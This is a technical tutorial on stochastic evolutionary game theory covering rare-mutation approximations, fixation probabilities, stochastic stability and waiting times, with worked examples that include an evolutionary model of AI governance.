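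At mutation–selection balance, mutation reintroduces types as fast as selection and drift remove them. In an infinite population, this balance is often a fixed mix of types. A finite population's composition keeps changing, so the balance is instead a stationary distribution, which gives the long-run share of time the population spends in each state. If the population can eventually reach every state from every other, this distribution is unique and does not depend on the starting state.

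### The rare-mutation recipe

With many types, the full stationary distribution is hard to calculate. A hundred individuals of 16 possible types can form about 2 × 10¹⁸ mixes. If mutations are so rare that each mutant dies out or takes over before the next one appears, the calculation needs only the 16 states in which everyone has the same type. *Co-evolutionary Dynamics of Collective Action with Signaling for a Quorum* uses this shortcut for a model with 16 strategies.

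The general method comes from *Imitation Processes with Small Mutations* (Fudenberg and Imhof, 2006). For K types with equally frequent mutations between them, the method is as follows.

1. List the K states in which everyone has the same type.
2. For each ordered pair of types i and j, calculate the probability ρᵢⱼ that a lone j takes over a population of i's.
3. Build a K × K transition matrix. The entry in row i and column j is ρᵢⱼ/(K−1), where 1/(K−1) is the chance that a mutant in a population of i's is a j. The diagonal entry is whatever brings the row's total to 1.
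4. Find the shares of time that one application of the matrix leaves unchanged and that add up to 1.

For two types, step 4 means that moves from all A to all B must be as frequent as moves back, so

share of time at A = ρ_A/(ρ_A + ρ_B).

The mutation rate does not appear in this formula. Halving it makes the population wait twice as long in every state, so the shares stay the same. (They do change if some mutations are more frequent than others.)

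Fudenberg and Imhof prove that the true stationary distribution approaches these shares as the mutation rate ε goes to zero, under three conditions. First, a type that has died out can return only by mutation, and without mutation every mixed population eventually becomes uniform. Second, two or more mutants appear at once much less often than a single one. Third, the matrix has only one stationary distribution, which rules out cases where the population can get stuck in either of two separate sets of states. McAvoy (2015), in *Comment on "Imitation processes with small mutations"*, gives another proof and extends the result to some processes in which not every state can be reached from every other.

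The shortcut works because the fraction of time the population spends with two types present is of order ε, and the fraction with three or more is even smaller. The dynamics among three or more types therefore don't affect the limit.

### Long-run shares in the running game

In the running game with w = 0.1 and fitness = 1 + w × payoff, the Moran process gives these results:

| N | Lone A takes over | Lone B takes over | Share of time at A |
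| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 31.4% | 32.9% | 49% |
| 10 | 8.4% | 6.8% | 55% |
| 100 | 0.09% | 0.003% | 97% |

The population spends 64% of its time at A when N = 20 and 84% when N = 50. Both fixation probabilities fall as the population grows, but B's falls much faster because A's modest average advantage compounds over more mixes of A and B. Under the Fermi process, A's share of the time is exactly 1/(1 + e^(−β(N−4)/2)), which is one half at N = 4 and approaches 1 as N increases.

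A forecast that A will be the common type is therefore nearly useless at N = 10 but quite reliable at N = 100, even though the payoffs and selection strength are the same. In the long run, a population of 10 is still all B 45% of the time.

Population size can matter even more when selection is strong. Fudenberg and Imhof give a game with three types, each of which is the best reply to itself. Against its own kind, type 1 earns 1, type 2 earns 2.5 and type 3 earns 4. With fitness equal to payoff, the population spends 72% of its time at type 1, 6% at type 2 and 22% at type 3 when N = 10. When N = 50, the shares are 8%, almost 0% and 92%. Type 3 is risk-dominant against type 1, but a lone 3 in a population of 1's earns 0.1 per meeting while the residents earn about 1.1. When N = 10, this initial disadvantage outweighs the high payoff that 3's earn once they are common, and a lone 1 is about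 five times as likely to take over a population of 3's as a lone 3 is to take over a population of 1's.

### A cycle of defection and cooperation

With three types, the population can also cycle between them. Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2005), in *Evolutionary cycles of cooperation and defection*, studied three strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players meet for several rounds and each chooses whether to cooperate in each round. AllD always defects, AllC always cooperates, and tit-for-tat (TFT) cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. AllD is the only strategy that scores strictly higher against itself than either alternative scores against it. Even so, Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak found that a finite population cycles from AllD to TFT to AllC and back to AllD, and that it can spend almost all of its time at TFT.

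A small worked example reproduces the cycle. Suppose that cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other player 3, and that each pair plays ten rounds. The average payoffs per round are:

| | against AllD | against TFT | against AllC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AllD earns | 0 | 0.3 | 3 |
| TFT earns | −0.1 | 2 | 2 |
| AllC earns | −1 | 2 | 2 |

With N = 100 and the Fermi rule at β = 0.1, a lone mutant takes over with these probabilities:

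| Residents | AllD mutant | TFT mutant | AllC mutant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AllD | – | 2.7% | 0.0004% |
| TFT | 0.001% | – | 1% |
| AllC | 9.8% | 1% | – |

TFT loses only 0.1 per round to AllD and gains a lot once it has a few partners of its own kind. A single TFT mutant is therefore more likely to take over an AllD population than a neutral mutant, whose chance would be 1%. Defectors almost never replace TFT directly. But TFT and AllC earn the same when there are no defectors, so AllC can replace TFT by drift, and defectors then exploit AllC. In the stationary distribution, the population spends 70% of its time at TFT, 24% at AllD and 6% at AllC. In a population of ten, the figures are 40%, 38% and 22%, because drift is stronger and payoff differences have less effect.

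*Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* describes the same cycle for players who sometimes make mistakes. At N = 100, a single TFT player takes over a population of AllD players with probability 1.3%, only slightly above the neutral value of 1%. The step from TFT to AllC is easier than in the example above, because one accidental defection can set off a long series of retaliations between two TFT players, while AllC players keep cooperating.

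### How rare is rare enough

For a process that changes one individual at a time, it is possible to check the recipe against the exact answer. In the long run, moves from j − 1 A's up to j must be as frequent as moves back down. If ψⱼ is the share of time with j A's, then

ψⱼ₋₁ T⁺ⱼ₋₁ = ψⱼ T⁻ⱼ,

where T⁺ and T⁻ now include mutation. Starting from ψ₀ and applying this N times gives every other share as a multiple of ψ₀, and they must add up to 1. For the running game at N = 10 and w = 0.1, with μ as the probability that an offspring has the other type than its parent, the results are:

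| μ | Average share of A's | Time with both types present |
| --- | --- | --- |
| close to 0 | 55.1% | close to 0 |
| 0.001 | 55.0% | 2% |
| 0.01 | 54.4% | 20% |
| 0.1 | 51.6% | 84% |

At μ = 0.01, both types are present a fifth of the time, so the recipe is wrong about the population's makeup, but it still gives a good estimate of the average share of A's.

A rough check requires only the unconditional fixation time t, about 24 steps here. The population is mixed for about μt/(1 + μt) of the time, which is 2% at μ = 0.001 and 19% at μ = 0.01.

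In *How small are small mutation rates?*, Wu, Gokhale and colleagues (2011) turn this kind of check into a theorem for two types. They measure the recipe's error by the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between the true shares and the recipe's. This distance is 0 if the two distributions are the same and 1 if they have no state in common. For every game except coexistence games, the error stays below a chosen tolerance if μ is below that tolerance divided by a quantity that grows like N ln N. This holds for the Fermi process, the Moran process and many other imitation rules.

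People often shorten this to "μ must be below 1/(N ln N)", which allows mutation rates that are too high. At N = 100, this bound is about 0.002. At that mutation rate, a population of two equally fit types under the Fermi process contains both types about 85% of the time. The figure falls to 10% at μ = 0.0001 and to 1% at μ = 0.00001. The expression 1/(N ln N) describes how the limit shrinks as the population grows, but the limit also depends on the tolerance and on constants that the expression omits.

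Coexistence games require much lower mutation rates, because selection keeps bringing both types back towards a stable mix. Wu and colleagues show that μ must be below a threshold of order e^(−N)/√N, which is about 0.00001 at N = 10 and 4 × 10⁻⁴⁵ at N = 100. Meeting this condition does not guarantee a good approximation. In the snowdrift game with 20 drivers, fixation took on the order of a billion steps, so mutants would have to appear much less than once in that time. No real population is likely to meet that requirement. The problem disappears when selection is weak enough for Nβ to be about 1, and the N ln N scaling then applies to all two-type games.

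No such theorem exists for three or more types, but Wu and colleagues "optimistically speculate" that their result also holds there when no group of types has a stable mixture.

### When mutation is frequent

If mutants appear before earlier ones have gone, a type's long-run success is better measured by its abundance, its average frequency over time. In *Mutation-selection equilibrium in games with multiple strategies*, Antal, Traulsen and colleagues (2009) derive conditions on abundance for any mutation rate, assuming that N is large and selection is weak enough for Nw to be small. In their model, an offspring mutates with probability μ and then takes one of the n types at random, possibly its parent's.

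Mutation alone would give each type an average frequency of 1/n, and whenever a type is more common than that, mutation reduces it on average. A type can therefore stay above 1/n in the long run only if selection increases it on average. Under weak selection, one can work out that average by using the mixes that a neutral population would visit. The result is that type k has an abundance above 1/n if

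L_k + Nμ H_k > 0.

The two parts depend only on the payoffs. Write aₖᵢ for what k earns against i. Then

L_k = (1/n) Σᵢ (aₖₖ + aₖᵢ − aᵢₖ − aᵢᵢ),

which adds up k's pairwise contests, each with the same comparison that decides risk dominance. H_k is k's average payoff against an even mix of all types, minus the average payoff of everyone in that mix. When Nμ is far below 1, the population usually contains one type and occasionally two, so pairwise contests decide and L_k dominates. When Nμ is far above 1, all types are always present in nearly equal numbers, and the type with the highest payoff in that even mix is the most common. In between, the two parts add, with Nμ as the weight. To compare two types, one compares their values of L + NμH.

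With only two types, H is half of L, so the mutation rate cannot change which type is more common. In a finite population, A is more abundant under the same condition that gives it the higher fixation probability, which is N > 4 in the running game. Antal, Nowak and Traulsen (2009) showed in *Strategy Abundance in 2×2 Games for Arbitrary Mutation Rates* that this holds at any selection strength for the Fermi process and the Moran process with exponential fitness. More mutation only reduces the difference in abundance, as in the table above.

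With three types, the mutation rate can determine which is most common in the long run. Antal and colleagues start from a one-shot prisoner's dilemma in which cooperators earn 10 against each other and 1 against defectors, while defectors earn 11 against cooperators and 2 against each other. With only these two types, defectors are more common at every mutation rate. They then add loners, who do not play, so both sides earn 0 in any meeting with a loner.

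| | L | H |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperators | 8/3 | 1 |
| Defectors | 4/3 | 5/3 |
| Loners | −4 | −8/3 |

Cooperators are the most common type when Nμ is below 2, and defectors are when it is above 2. At N = 100, this threshold is a mutation rate of 2%. Loners affect the result even though nobody would choose to be one. When mutations are rare, the population sometimes drifts to all loners, and cooperators invade it more easily than defectors because cooperators earn 10 with each other, while defectors earn 2. When mutations are frequent, cooperators always have defectors around, and defectors earn more in an even mix of the three types (4.33 against 3.67).

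The same method shows which parts of the TFT result depend on rare mutation. For ten rounds under weak selection, TFT is more common than AllD at any mutation rate if the benefit of cooperation is more than 2.33 times its cost. The frequency of AllC never exceeds one third when mutations are rare, but it does when they are frequent and the benefit is more than 4.33 times the cost.

### Signs that someone has misused the recipe

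The most common warning sign is a paper that assumes mutation is rare without giving a rate or comparing it with the time a mutant takes to die out or take over. The rare-mutation method is poorly suited to behaviour that people change on a whim every few weeks if that behaviour takes years to spread through a population.

A pair of types that coexist is a more serious problem, and it is easy to overlook because the fixation formulas still give an answer and the matrix looks normal. One can find such pairs by checking the payoffs for any two types that each do better than the other when rare. If there are any, the analysis should either include the mixture as a state or use simulations with a realistic mutation rate.

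The recipe also assumes that new types enter the population as single mutants, so it does not fit a company that switches a whole department to a new practice at once. It does not fit players who use introspection either, since they can bring back an extinct type without a mutation.

The list of types can change the result as well. Suppose we split B in the running game at N = 10 into two types, B1 and B2, that behave identically. In a population of B1's, half of the mutants are now B2's, so A gets half as many chances to take over. Mutants in a population of A's are all B's, as before. A's share of time therefore drops from 55% to 38%. *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* proposes principles for choosing the set, starting with the requirement that the strategies be unbiased and computationally equivalent. A simple test is to add or remove a plausible strategy and see whether the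 ranking changes.

When mutation is rare, a share of 55% for A means that the whole population is A 55% of the time and has almost no A individuals the rest of the time. It does not mean that 55% of the population is A at any one time.

### An application to AI regulation

Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025), in *Media and responsible AI governance*, use the recipe to study when companies would develop AI safely. Their model has four populations with two options each:

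- developers build safe or unsafe systems;
- regulators enforce the rules at a cost, or do not;
- commentators in the media pay to investigate, or make a recommendation without investigating;
- users follow the commentators' recommendations, or never adopt AI.

Individuals copy others in their own population under the Fermi rule. A state now consists of one option for each population, which gives 16 states, and each transition changes only one population. In the main results, β is 0.1 and there are 100 users, 100 developers and 100 regulators.

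If commentators always report accurately on developers, the model spends most of its time in a state where users trust the recommendations, developers build safely and regulators do not enforce. Unsafe products get bad reviews and nobody adopts them, so enforcement adds little. If commentators report on regulators instead, enforcement becomes necessary, and full cooperation is common unless regulation is very expensive. If commentators can choose whether to investigate, but gain little from being right and lose little from being wrong, accurate reporting collapses and unsafe development increases.

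Balabanova and colleagues assume small mutation rates but give no figure. Their formula divides each fixation probability by four, although the text refers to three populations, but this doesn't affect the long-run shares because the factor is the same for every transition. Coexistence within a single population is not a concern, because payoffs depend only on what the other three populations do, so either one option is better or the two are tied. Users face a tie, for example, when commentators investigate and developers are unsafe, because they earn nothing whether or not they follow recommendations. Their behaviour then drifts, and mutations have to be rarer for the recipe to hold. Balabanova and colleagues also give conditions under which no equilibrium has all four populations mixed, but these do not exclude equilibria in which only some are.

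The population size is a more doubtful assumption. With β = 0.1 and N = 100, Nβ is 10, so selection is strong. Suppose commentators report accurately on developers, who build safely, and enforcement lowers a regulator's payoff by 0.5. If regulators alone could change strategy, a population of 100 would spend 99% of the time not enforcing, while a population of five would spend 55%. Most countries have closer to five AI regulators than to 100, so the model's near-certain prediction that regulators will stop enforcing depends heavily on the population size, which the figures hold fixed.

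## Finding the stochastically stable equilibrium

Fixation probabilities make sense only for types that spread by copying. Economists often assume instead that players can work out their best reply, which is the strategy with the highest payoff against what the others are doing. Players usually choose it but sometimes err and choose another. A coordination game has several equilibria, each of which would last forever if nobody erred. Economists ask which of them the population will occupy most of the time when errors are very rare.

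Dean Foster and Peyton Young introduced the idea of a stochastically stable state in 1990, and two papers developed it for coordination games in 1993. In *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, by Kandori, Mailath and Rob, strategies become more or less common according to their current relative success, and mutations can occur in every period. In Young's *The Evolution of Conventions*, players choose a best reply based on incomplete information about past play, and occasionally make mistakes. When mutations or mistakes are very unlikely, one equilibrium typically prevails almost all of the time. With two strategies, both models select the risk-dominant equilibrium.

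### Counting errors

The procedure has four steps.

1. Find the states in which the population settles if nobody errs. In a coordination game, these are normally the states in which everyone plays the same strategy.
2. For each ordered pair of these states, find the fewest errors that can take the population from one to the other, with best replies doing the rest. This number is the cost of the move.
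3. For each state, draw one arrow out of every other state, so that following the arrows always leads to the chosen state. Such a set of arrows is called a tree. Add up the costs of its arrows, and keep the cheapest tree into each state.
4. Compare these totals. The state with the lowest total is stochastically stable, and a tie can leave more than one.

The method uses trees because of a general theorem about random processes with a finite number of states. The long-run share of time that such a process spends in a state is proportional to a sum over all the trees that lead to that state, where each tree contributes the product of the probabilities of its moves. If players err with probability ε, a move that needs k errors has a probability of order ε^k, so a tree that needs m errors in total contributes a term of order ε^m. With ε = 0.01, a tree that needs four errors therefore outweighs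 one that needs six by a factor of roughly 10,000, and this factor grows without limit as ε approaches zero.

In the running game with ten players, each player faces nine others. A is the best reply if at least four of them play A. Starting from all B, four errors are enough to reach all A, because the next B player to reconsider sees four A's and switches, and the others can follow. Starting from all A, it takes six errors before one of the remaining A players sees only three other A's and switches to B. With 100 players, the numbers are 40 and 60. There are only two states, so each tree is a single arrow. The tree into A requires errors by about 40% of the population and the tree into B by about 60%, so A is stochastically stable.

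### A third strategy that changes the winner

With more than two strategies, comparing them in pairs can give the wrong answer. A standard example has these payoffs:

| | against 1 | against 2 | against 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 earns | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 earns | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| 3 earns | 0 | 5 | 8 |

Strategy 3 seems the most likely to be selected in the long run, because it gives the highest payoff when everyone uses it and is risk-dominant against each of the others. For example, against an even mix of 2 and 3, it earns 6.5 while strategy 2 earns 6. Against an even mix of 1 and 3, it earns 4 while strategy 1 earns 3.

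In a large population, the moves that matter cost the following.

- From 1 to 2: 12.5% of players must err. Once an eighth of the population plays 2, strategies 1 and 2 both earn 5.25.
- From 2 to 3: 40% must err by playing 3.
- From 3 to 2: 60% must err if they all play 2, but only 37.5% if they all play 1. Strategy 2 earns 5 against both 1 and 3, whereas strategy 3 earns nothing against 1. With three eighths of the population playing 1, strategies 2 and 3 both earn 5, and any further error makes 2 the best reply.

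The minimum-resistance tree into 3 runs from 1 to 2 and from 2 to 3, and has a resistance of 52.5%. The minimum-resistance tree into 2 has arrows from 1 and from 3, and has a resistance of 50%. Any tree into 1 has a resistance over 100%, because strategy 1 is a best reply only when at least five sixths of the players already use it. Strategy 2 is therefore stochastically stable, even though it loses the pairwise comparison with 3. Strategy 1 is almost never in use, but leaving it out of the model would lead to the wrong equilibrium, because the population needs the fewest errors to leave 3 when those errors are towards 1.

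### Ellison's shortcut

The number of possible trees grows quickly with the number of states. With ten states, there are 100 million trees into each one. *Basins of Attraction, Long-Run Stochastic Stability, and the Speed of Step-by-Step Evolution* (Ellison, 2000) gives a test that often avoids searching them. The radius of a state is the fewest errors that can take the population out of its basin of attraction. The coradius is the fewest errors that can bring the population to the state from wherever it is hardest to reach. If the radius is larger than the coradius, the state is stochastically stable.

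In the running game, A has a radius of about 60% and a coradius of about 40%, so it passes the radius-coradius test. In the three-strategy game, strategy 2 has a radius of 40%. For the population to reach strategy 2, 12.5% of its members must mutate if it starts at strategy 1, and 37.5% if it starts at strategy 3. The coradius is the larger of these, 37.5%, so strategy 2 also passes.

Evolution is faster when it can proceed in small steps, because the population can stay in an intermediate state until the next errors occur. Ellison's modified coradius accounts for this by subtracting the radius of each such intermediate state from the total resistance of the path.

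The test can still fail. Suppose that three conventions X, Y and Z lie in a row and that the population can move only between neighbours, at these costs in errors:

| Move | Cost |
| --- | --- |
| X to Y | 3 |
| Y to X | 2 |
| Y to Z | 6 |
| Z to Y | 4 |

The tree into X requires 2 + 4 = 6 errors, the tree into Y requires 3 + 4 = 7 and the tree into Z requires 3 + 6 = 9, so X is stochastically stable. But X has a radius of only 3. Reaching it from Z takes 4 + 2 errors, less the 2 needed to leave Y, so its modified coradius is 4. This exceeds the radius, so X fails the test. Y and Z fail as well. The test succeeds for X and Y as a pair, because leaving the pair takes six errors and entering it takes four. This rules out Z but doesn't settle whether X or Y is stable. *A ‘Dual’-Improved Shortcut to the Long Run* describes both failures, in which the test identifies nothing or only a larger set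 that contains the answer, and derives a necessary and sufficient condition. With only three states, writing out the trees is just as easy.

### When one mutant is enough

Counting errors works because, between errors, the population moves only towards the nearby equilibrium. In the Moran process, however, a lone mutant's type can take over by chance, so moving between A and B takes only one mutation in either direction. Both trees therefore require one mutation, and counting mutations can't determine which equilibrium is stochastically stable.

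Fudenberg, Nowak and colleagues (2006), in *Evolutionary game dynamics in finite populations with strong selection and weak mutation*, prove that in the Moran process the population spends a positive share of its time in each uniform state as the mutation rate goes to zero, whatever the population size. Both states are therefore stochastically stable by the usual definition, and one needs the fixation probabilities to find each state's share, as in the rare-mutation recipe. Fudenberg and colleagues call a strategy "favored" if its uniform state's share is above one half, and "selected" if that share approaches 1 as the population grows.

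The next table compares the two approaches in the running example. In the best-reply process, one randomly chosen player reconsiders at each step and errs with probability ε. The Moran process has w = 0.1 and very rare mutation. The last three columns show the time the population spends at all A divided by the time it spends at all B.

| N | Errors to leave B, to leave A | Best reply, ε = 0.1 | Best reply, ε = 0.01 | Moran process |
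| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 1, 2 | 9 | 99 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 2, 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 4, 6 | 81 | 9,801 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 40, 60 | 1 × 10¹⁹ | 8 × 10³⁹ | 30 |

For best reply, the ratio is (1−ε)/ε raised to the difference between the two error counts. At N = 10, it grows without limit as errors become rarer, whereas the Moran ratio approaches 1.2. When errors are rare, ten players who choose best replies will therefore almost always play A, but ten who copy one another in this way will not.

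At N = 3 the two approaches favor different strategies. With one A and two B's, each B earns 2.5 and the A earns 1, so the Moran process usually copies a B. But a B player choosing its best reply faces one A and one B, and would raise its payoff from 2.5 to 3 by switching to A.

Unequal error rates also matter more in the Moran process than in the best-reply process. If mutations from A to B are twice as frequent as mutations from B to A, the Moran ratio at N = 10 halves to 0.6, and B becomes the more common type. In the best-reply process with errors of 2% at A and 1% at B, the ratio is still about 144 in favour of A, and it grows without limit if both error rates shrink together.

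Counting errors fails when players sometimes copy a strategy that is doing worse, as they do under the Moran and Fermi rules. Fudenberg and colleagues note that players also copy in some of the earlier models, but there they copy whichever strategy currently earns most. Those players move to a worse-paid strategy only by mistake, so counting errors still works.

### When imitation selects a different equilibrium

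In the running game, both approaches select A as the population grows. They do not always agree in large populations, however. Fudenberg and colleagues show that the Moran process need not select the risk-dominant strategy, even if that strategy also gives everyone the higher payoff.

A strategy is risk-dominant if it has the higher payoff averaged over all mixes from 0% to 100% A. The Moran process compares averages of the logarithm of fitness instead, because the ratio of the two fixation probabilities is a product of fitness ratios, one for each mix. When fitness equals payoff, a large population selects A if

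∫₀¹ ln[b + (a−b)x] dx > ∫₀¹ ln[d + (c−d)x] dx.

Logarithms penalise very low payoffs heavily. Fudenberg and colleagues give the example a = 16, b = 8, c = 1 and d = 24. Players earn 24 each if everyone plays B and 16 each if everyone plays A. B is also risk-dominant, since c + d = 25 and a + b = 24. With 100 players, it takes 52 errors to leave B and 48 to leave A, so the best-reply process selects B. But the two integrals are 2.47 for A and 2.32 for B, so the Moran process selects A, and at N = 100 it spends about nine million times as long at A as at B.

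A lone B among A's earns 1 while the residents earn about 16, so it has hardly any chance of being copied. A lone A among B's earns 8 against about 24, a much smaller handicap in relative terms. Counting errors measures only how far the population must move before the best reply changes. In the Moran process, the long-run outcome also depends on how strongly selection opposes the change at each mix along the way.

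This disagreement occurs only when selection is fairly strong. With fitness = 1 + w × payoff, a large population in this game selects A only when w is above roughly 0.04. Below that, fitness ratios depend almost entirely on payoff differences, and the population selects B. Under the Fermi rule, fitness ratios depend only on payoff differences, so a large population selects the risk-dominant strategy at any fixed selection strength.

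The trees are still useful for the Moran process if we weight their arrows by barriers to fixation instead of numbers of errors. In a coordination game, a lone newcomer's fixation probability falls with population size roughly as e^(−hN)/√N. The barrier height h is the integral of the log of the ratio of residents' to newcomers' fitness, taken over the population shares at which residents are fitter. For the running game with fitness equal to payoff, h is 0.19 for leaving B and 0.29 for leaving A. For three strategies, Fudenberg and colleagues add up these barriers along the arrows to find the strategy that a large population selects.

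They apply this to three languages. Speakers of languages 1, 2 and 3 earn 10, 9 and 8 when they meet someone who shares their language, and 1 when they meet anyone else. The Moran process selects language 1. If speakers of language 3 earn 2.5 instead of 1 with outsiders, the process selects language 3, although everyone would earn more if all spoke language 1. The method of counting errors still selects language 1, because it remains risk-dominant against both others. Under the replicator equation, language 1 has the largest basin of attraction, with 35.2% of starting mixes against 34.9% for language 3.

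### Does the kind of error matter?

So far every error has been equally likely, however much payoff the player loses by it. Sandholm's (2010) *Orders of limits for stationary distributions, stochastic dominance, and stochastic stability* covers a wider class of best-reply rules, in which larger errors are at least as rare as smaller ones. One of them is logit choice, which uses the same S-shaped function as the Fermi rule but compares what the player could earn from each strategy. Under logit choice, an error that loses twice as much payoff counts double when we add up the errors needed to leave an equilibrium.

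Replacing equally likely errors with logit choice can change which equilibrium is stochastically stable. Suppose that B's payoff is 3 higher than A's when fewer than 40% of players use A, and that A's is 1 higher otherwise. If all errors are equally likely, leaving B takes errors by 40% of the population and leaving A takes errors by 60%, so A is stochastically stable. Under logit choice, each error is weighted by the payoff it loses. The resistance is then 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 for leaving B and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for leaving A, so B is stochastically stable.

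Sandholm calls a strategy stochastically dominant if, for every size of payoff advantage, it has at least that advantage over a larger range of mixes than its rival does. A strategy is stable under every rule in the class if and only if it is stochastically dominant. When payoffs come from random meetings between pairs, as in the running game, they are linear in the mix, and stochastic dominance reduces to risk dominance. A is therefore stable whichever of these rules the players follow. This is no longer guaranteed if error rates can depend arbitrarily on the current state.

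### Which limit comes first

The predictions above assume rare errors, a large population or both. An analyst who assumes both can take either limit first or take them together. For two strategies under noisy best reply, Sandholm proves that all three approaches give the same stable state.

With imitation, the order of the two limits can matter. Sandholm (2012), in *Stochastic Imitative Game Dynamics with Committed Agents*, studies imitation rules that, like the Fermi rule, always leave some chance of copying the person observed. Both orders select the same equilibrium in two-strategy coordination games, apart from ties, but not in coexistence games. Swapping the rows of the running game gives a coexistence game in which the two types do equally well at 40% A. If mutation vanishes first, the population is all B nearly all the time. If the population grows first, it stays close to 40% A even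 when mutation is then made rarer.

The difference depends on which of two unlikely events takes longer to happen. A population near the mix has to drift against selection to lose one of its types, and a uniform population needs a mutation before it can return to the mix. If mutation is rare enough, the wait for a mutation is longer, so the population is usually uniform. In a large population with a fixed mutation rate, the wait for drift is longer, so the population is usually mixed.

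Sandholm suggests that assuming a vanishing mutation rate may suit genes, whose mutations can be very rare. He also mentions the argument that people experiment and err too often for this assumption to suit economic behaviour. That argument favours taking the large-population limit first.

Sandholm adds at least one committed agent for each strategy, who always plays it. Neither strategy can then disappear, because there is always someone left to copy. With a fixed number of committed agents, both orders of limits give the answer otherwise obtained by letting the population grow first. The model gives the same answer without mutation. In the swapped game, one permanent A player and one permanent B player are enough to keep a large population near 40% A.

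## Checking the waiting time and the assumptions about mutation

A is stochastically stable in the running game, but that could be useless for a forecast. A population that starts at B may take too long to reach A, and A may not be stochastically stable if players' errors arise in a different way.

### How long until the population leaves B?

In the model of Kandori, Mailath and Rob, everyone can revise in every period. Suppose each player chooses the best reply to the previous period's mix, but errs with probability ε and plays the other strategy. Ten players still need four errors to leave B, but now all four must fall in the same period, because after fewer errors everyone's best reply is still B. The chance of at least m errors among N players is a binomial sum:

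P = Σ C(N, j) ε^j (1−ε)^(N−j), for j from m to N,

where C(N, j) is the number of ways to choose j players out of N. The expected wait is about 1/P periods.

For N = 10 and ε = 0.05, the chance of exactly four errors is 210 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95⁶, or 0.00096. Adding the chance of five or more errors gives 0.00103, so the population leaves B after about 970 periods on average.

For N = 100, it takes 40 errors. There are 1.4 × 10²⁸ ways to choose the 40 players, but the chance that any particular 40 err and the other 60 do not is only 4 × 10⁻⁵⁴. The sum is 6 × 10⁻²⁶, and the expected wait is about 1.6 × 10²⁵ periods. At one period per second, this is tens of millions of times the age of the universe. Each extra player multiplies the wait by about 1.7.

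Rarer errors make the long-run prediction sharper but the wait longer. If the error rate falls from 5% to 1%, ten players take about 500,000 periods to leave B.

A similar calculation applies to copying rules. In the Moran process with rare mutation, A replaces B after about 1/(μρ_A) steps, where μ is the chance that an offspring mutates. With w = 0.1 and μ = 0.001, the wait is about 1,200 generations at N = 10 and 11,000 at N = 100.

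Ellison (1993), in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*, concluded that history largely determines play in a large population where anyone can meet anyone. If such a population starts at B, the practical forecast is that it stays at B, whichever state is stochastically stable.

### Local interaction on a ring

Ellison also showed that the wait can be short when players interact only with their neighbours. Suppose the players of the running game stand in a ring and each play only their two neighbours. A is the best reply to one A neighbour and one B neighbour, because it earns an average of 3, while B earns 2.5. Two adjacent A players therefore keep playing A, and the B players on either side of them switch to A. This block of A players grows by two per period until it covers the ring. A block of B players shrinks, because the players at its ends each have an A neighbour.

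It now takes only two errors to start the change, provided that they are next to each other. With a 5% error rate, a given pair of neighbours errs together once in 400 periods. The first such pair appears after about 42 periods in a ring of ten and after about five in a ring of 100. In a ring of a million, some 2,500 pairs appear every period. Counting only these pairs and ignoring later errors, half of a very large ring plays A after about 17 periods. (Isolated errors can spread too, so the true time is probably shorter.)

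This works quickly only if the neighbourhoods are small. If everyone plays the nearest eight people instead of two, the smallest block of A players that can survive has five members. A given set of five neighbours all err in the same period only once every 3.2 million periods on average. The wait still does not grow with the size of the ring, but it is short only if the ring is enormous.

### Frequent errors and large payoff gains

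*Fast convergence in evolutionary equilibrium selection* (Kreindler and Young, 2013) shows that the wait can also be short when everyone interacts with everyone, for players who err fairly often. Players follow the logit rule from the previous section, choosing A with probability 1/(1 + e^(−β(π_A − π_B))). Errors are most common near the break-even point of 40%, where they reduce a player's payoff by almost nothing.

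Kreindler and Young find a critical level of noise. Below it, the expected wait grows exponentially with N. Above it, the wait stays below a fixed limit however large the population is. The critical level depends on how much better A is, which they measure by

α = [(a − c) − (d − b)]/(d − b).

A player who deviates loses a − c when everyone else plays A and d − b when everyone else plays B. If the initial error rate (the chance of choosing A when nobody else does) is above about 12%, the transition is fast for every positive α. At lower error rates, it is fast only if α exceeds a threshold, which rises as errors become rarer.

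In the running game, the two losses are 3 and 2, so α = 0.5. For this value, Kreindler and Young's condition gives a critical error rate of about 6%, so a rate of 5% counts as slow. But the waits are very different from those with uniform errors. The table gives the average number of revisions per player before half the population plays A. For uniform errors, it gives the number of periods before enough players err at once.

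| Errors | N = 100 | N = 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5%, whatever they cost | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | about 10²⁴³ |
| logit, 5% at all B | 82 | about 1.8 million |
| logit, 10% at all B | about 7 | about 7 |

In the first two rows, players err equally often when everyone plays B. But under the logit rule, a B player who sees 25% A's chooses A a quarter of the time, so each error makes further errors more likely. The share of A usually stays around 10%, but once it passes about 25% by chance, it tends to keep rising. This happens easily with 100 players but rarely with 1,000. Knowing only that "players err 5% of the time" is therefore not enough to tell whether a population of 100 will leave B within a hundred revisions or never.

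A transition can also be fast because errors are so common that the population never settles on any particular state. Fudenberg, Imhof and Ellison (2019), in *Fast convergence in evolutionary models*, guard against this by requiring that the population reach the predicted set of states quickly and leave it slowly. In the running game with 10% logit errors, the population settles at about 95% A, so its behaviour is not mere noise.

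The "errors" can also reflect differences in taste. Kreindler and Young point out that a large population behaves in the same way if everyone always chooses the best option but some people have a fixed personal taste for A or for B, so a few enthusiasts can start the change.

Limited information can also shorten the waiting time. Kreindler and Young describe an earlier result by Sandholm for players who look at a small random sample instead of the whole population. In the running game, suppose each player observes two others and chooses the best reply without error. A is the best reply if at least one of the two plays A, which has probability 2x − x². This is greater than x whenever x is between 0 and 1, so in a large population A tends to spread from any positive starting share, and the 40% barrier disappears.

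### Which networks are slow?

Most populations are neither a ring nor a crowd in which everyone meets everyone. Montanari and Saberi (2008), in *Convergence to Equilibrium in Local Interaction Games and Ising Models*, show how the waiting time depends on the network when players use noisy best replies and noise is very low. The time to reach the risk-dominant equilibrium grows like e^(2βΓ), where Γ measures the highest barrier on the easiest route. The barrier at each point on a route rises with the number of links between players who have switched and players who have not, and falls with the advantage of the risk-dominant strategy.

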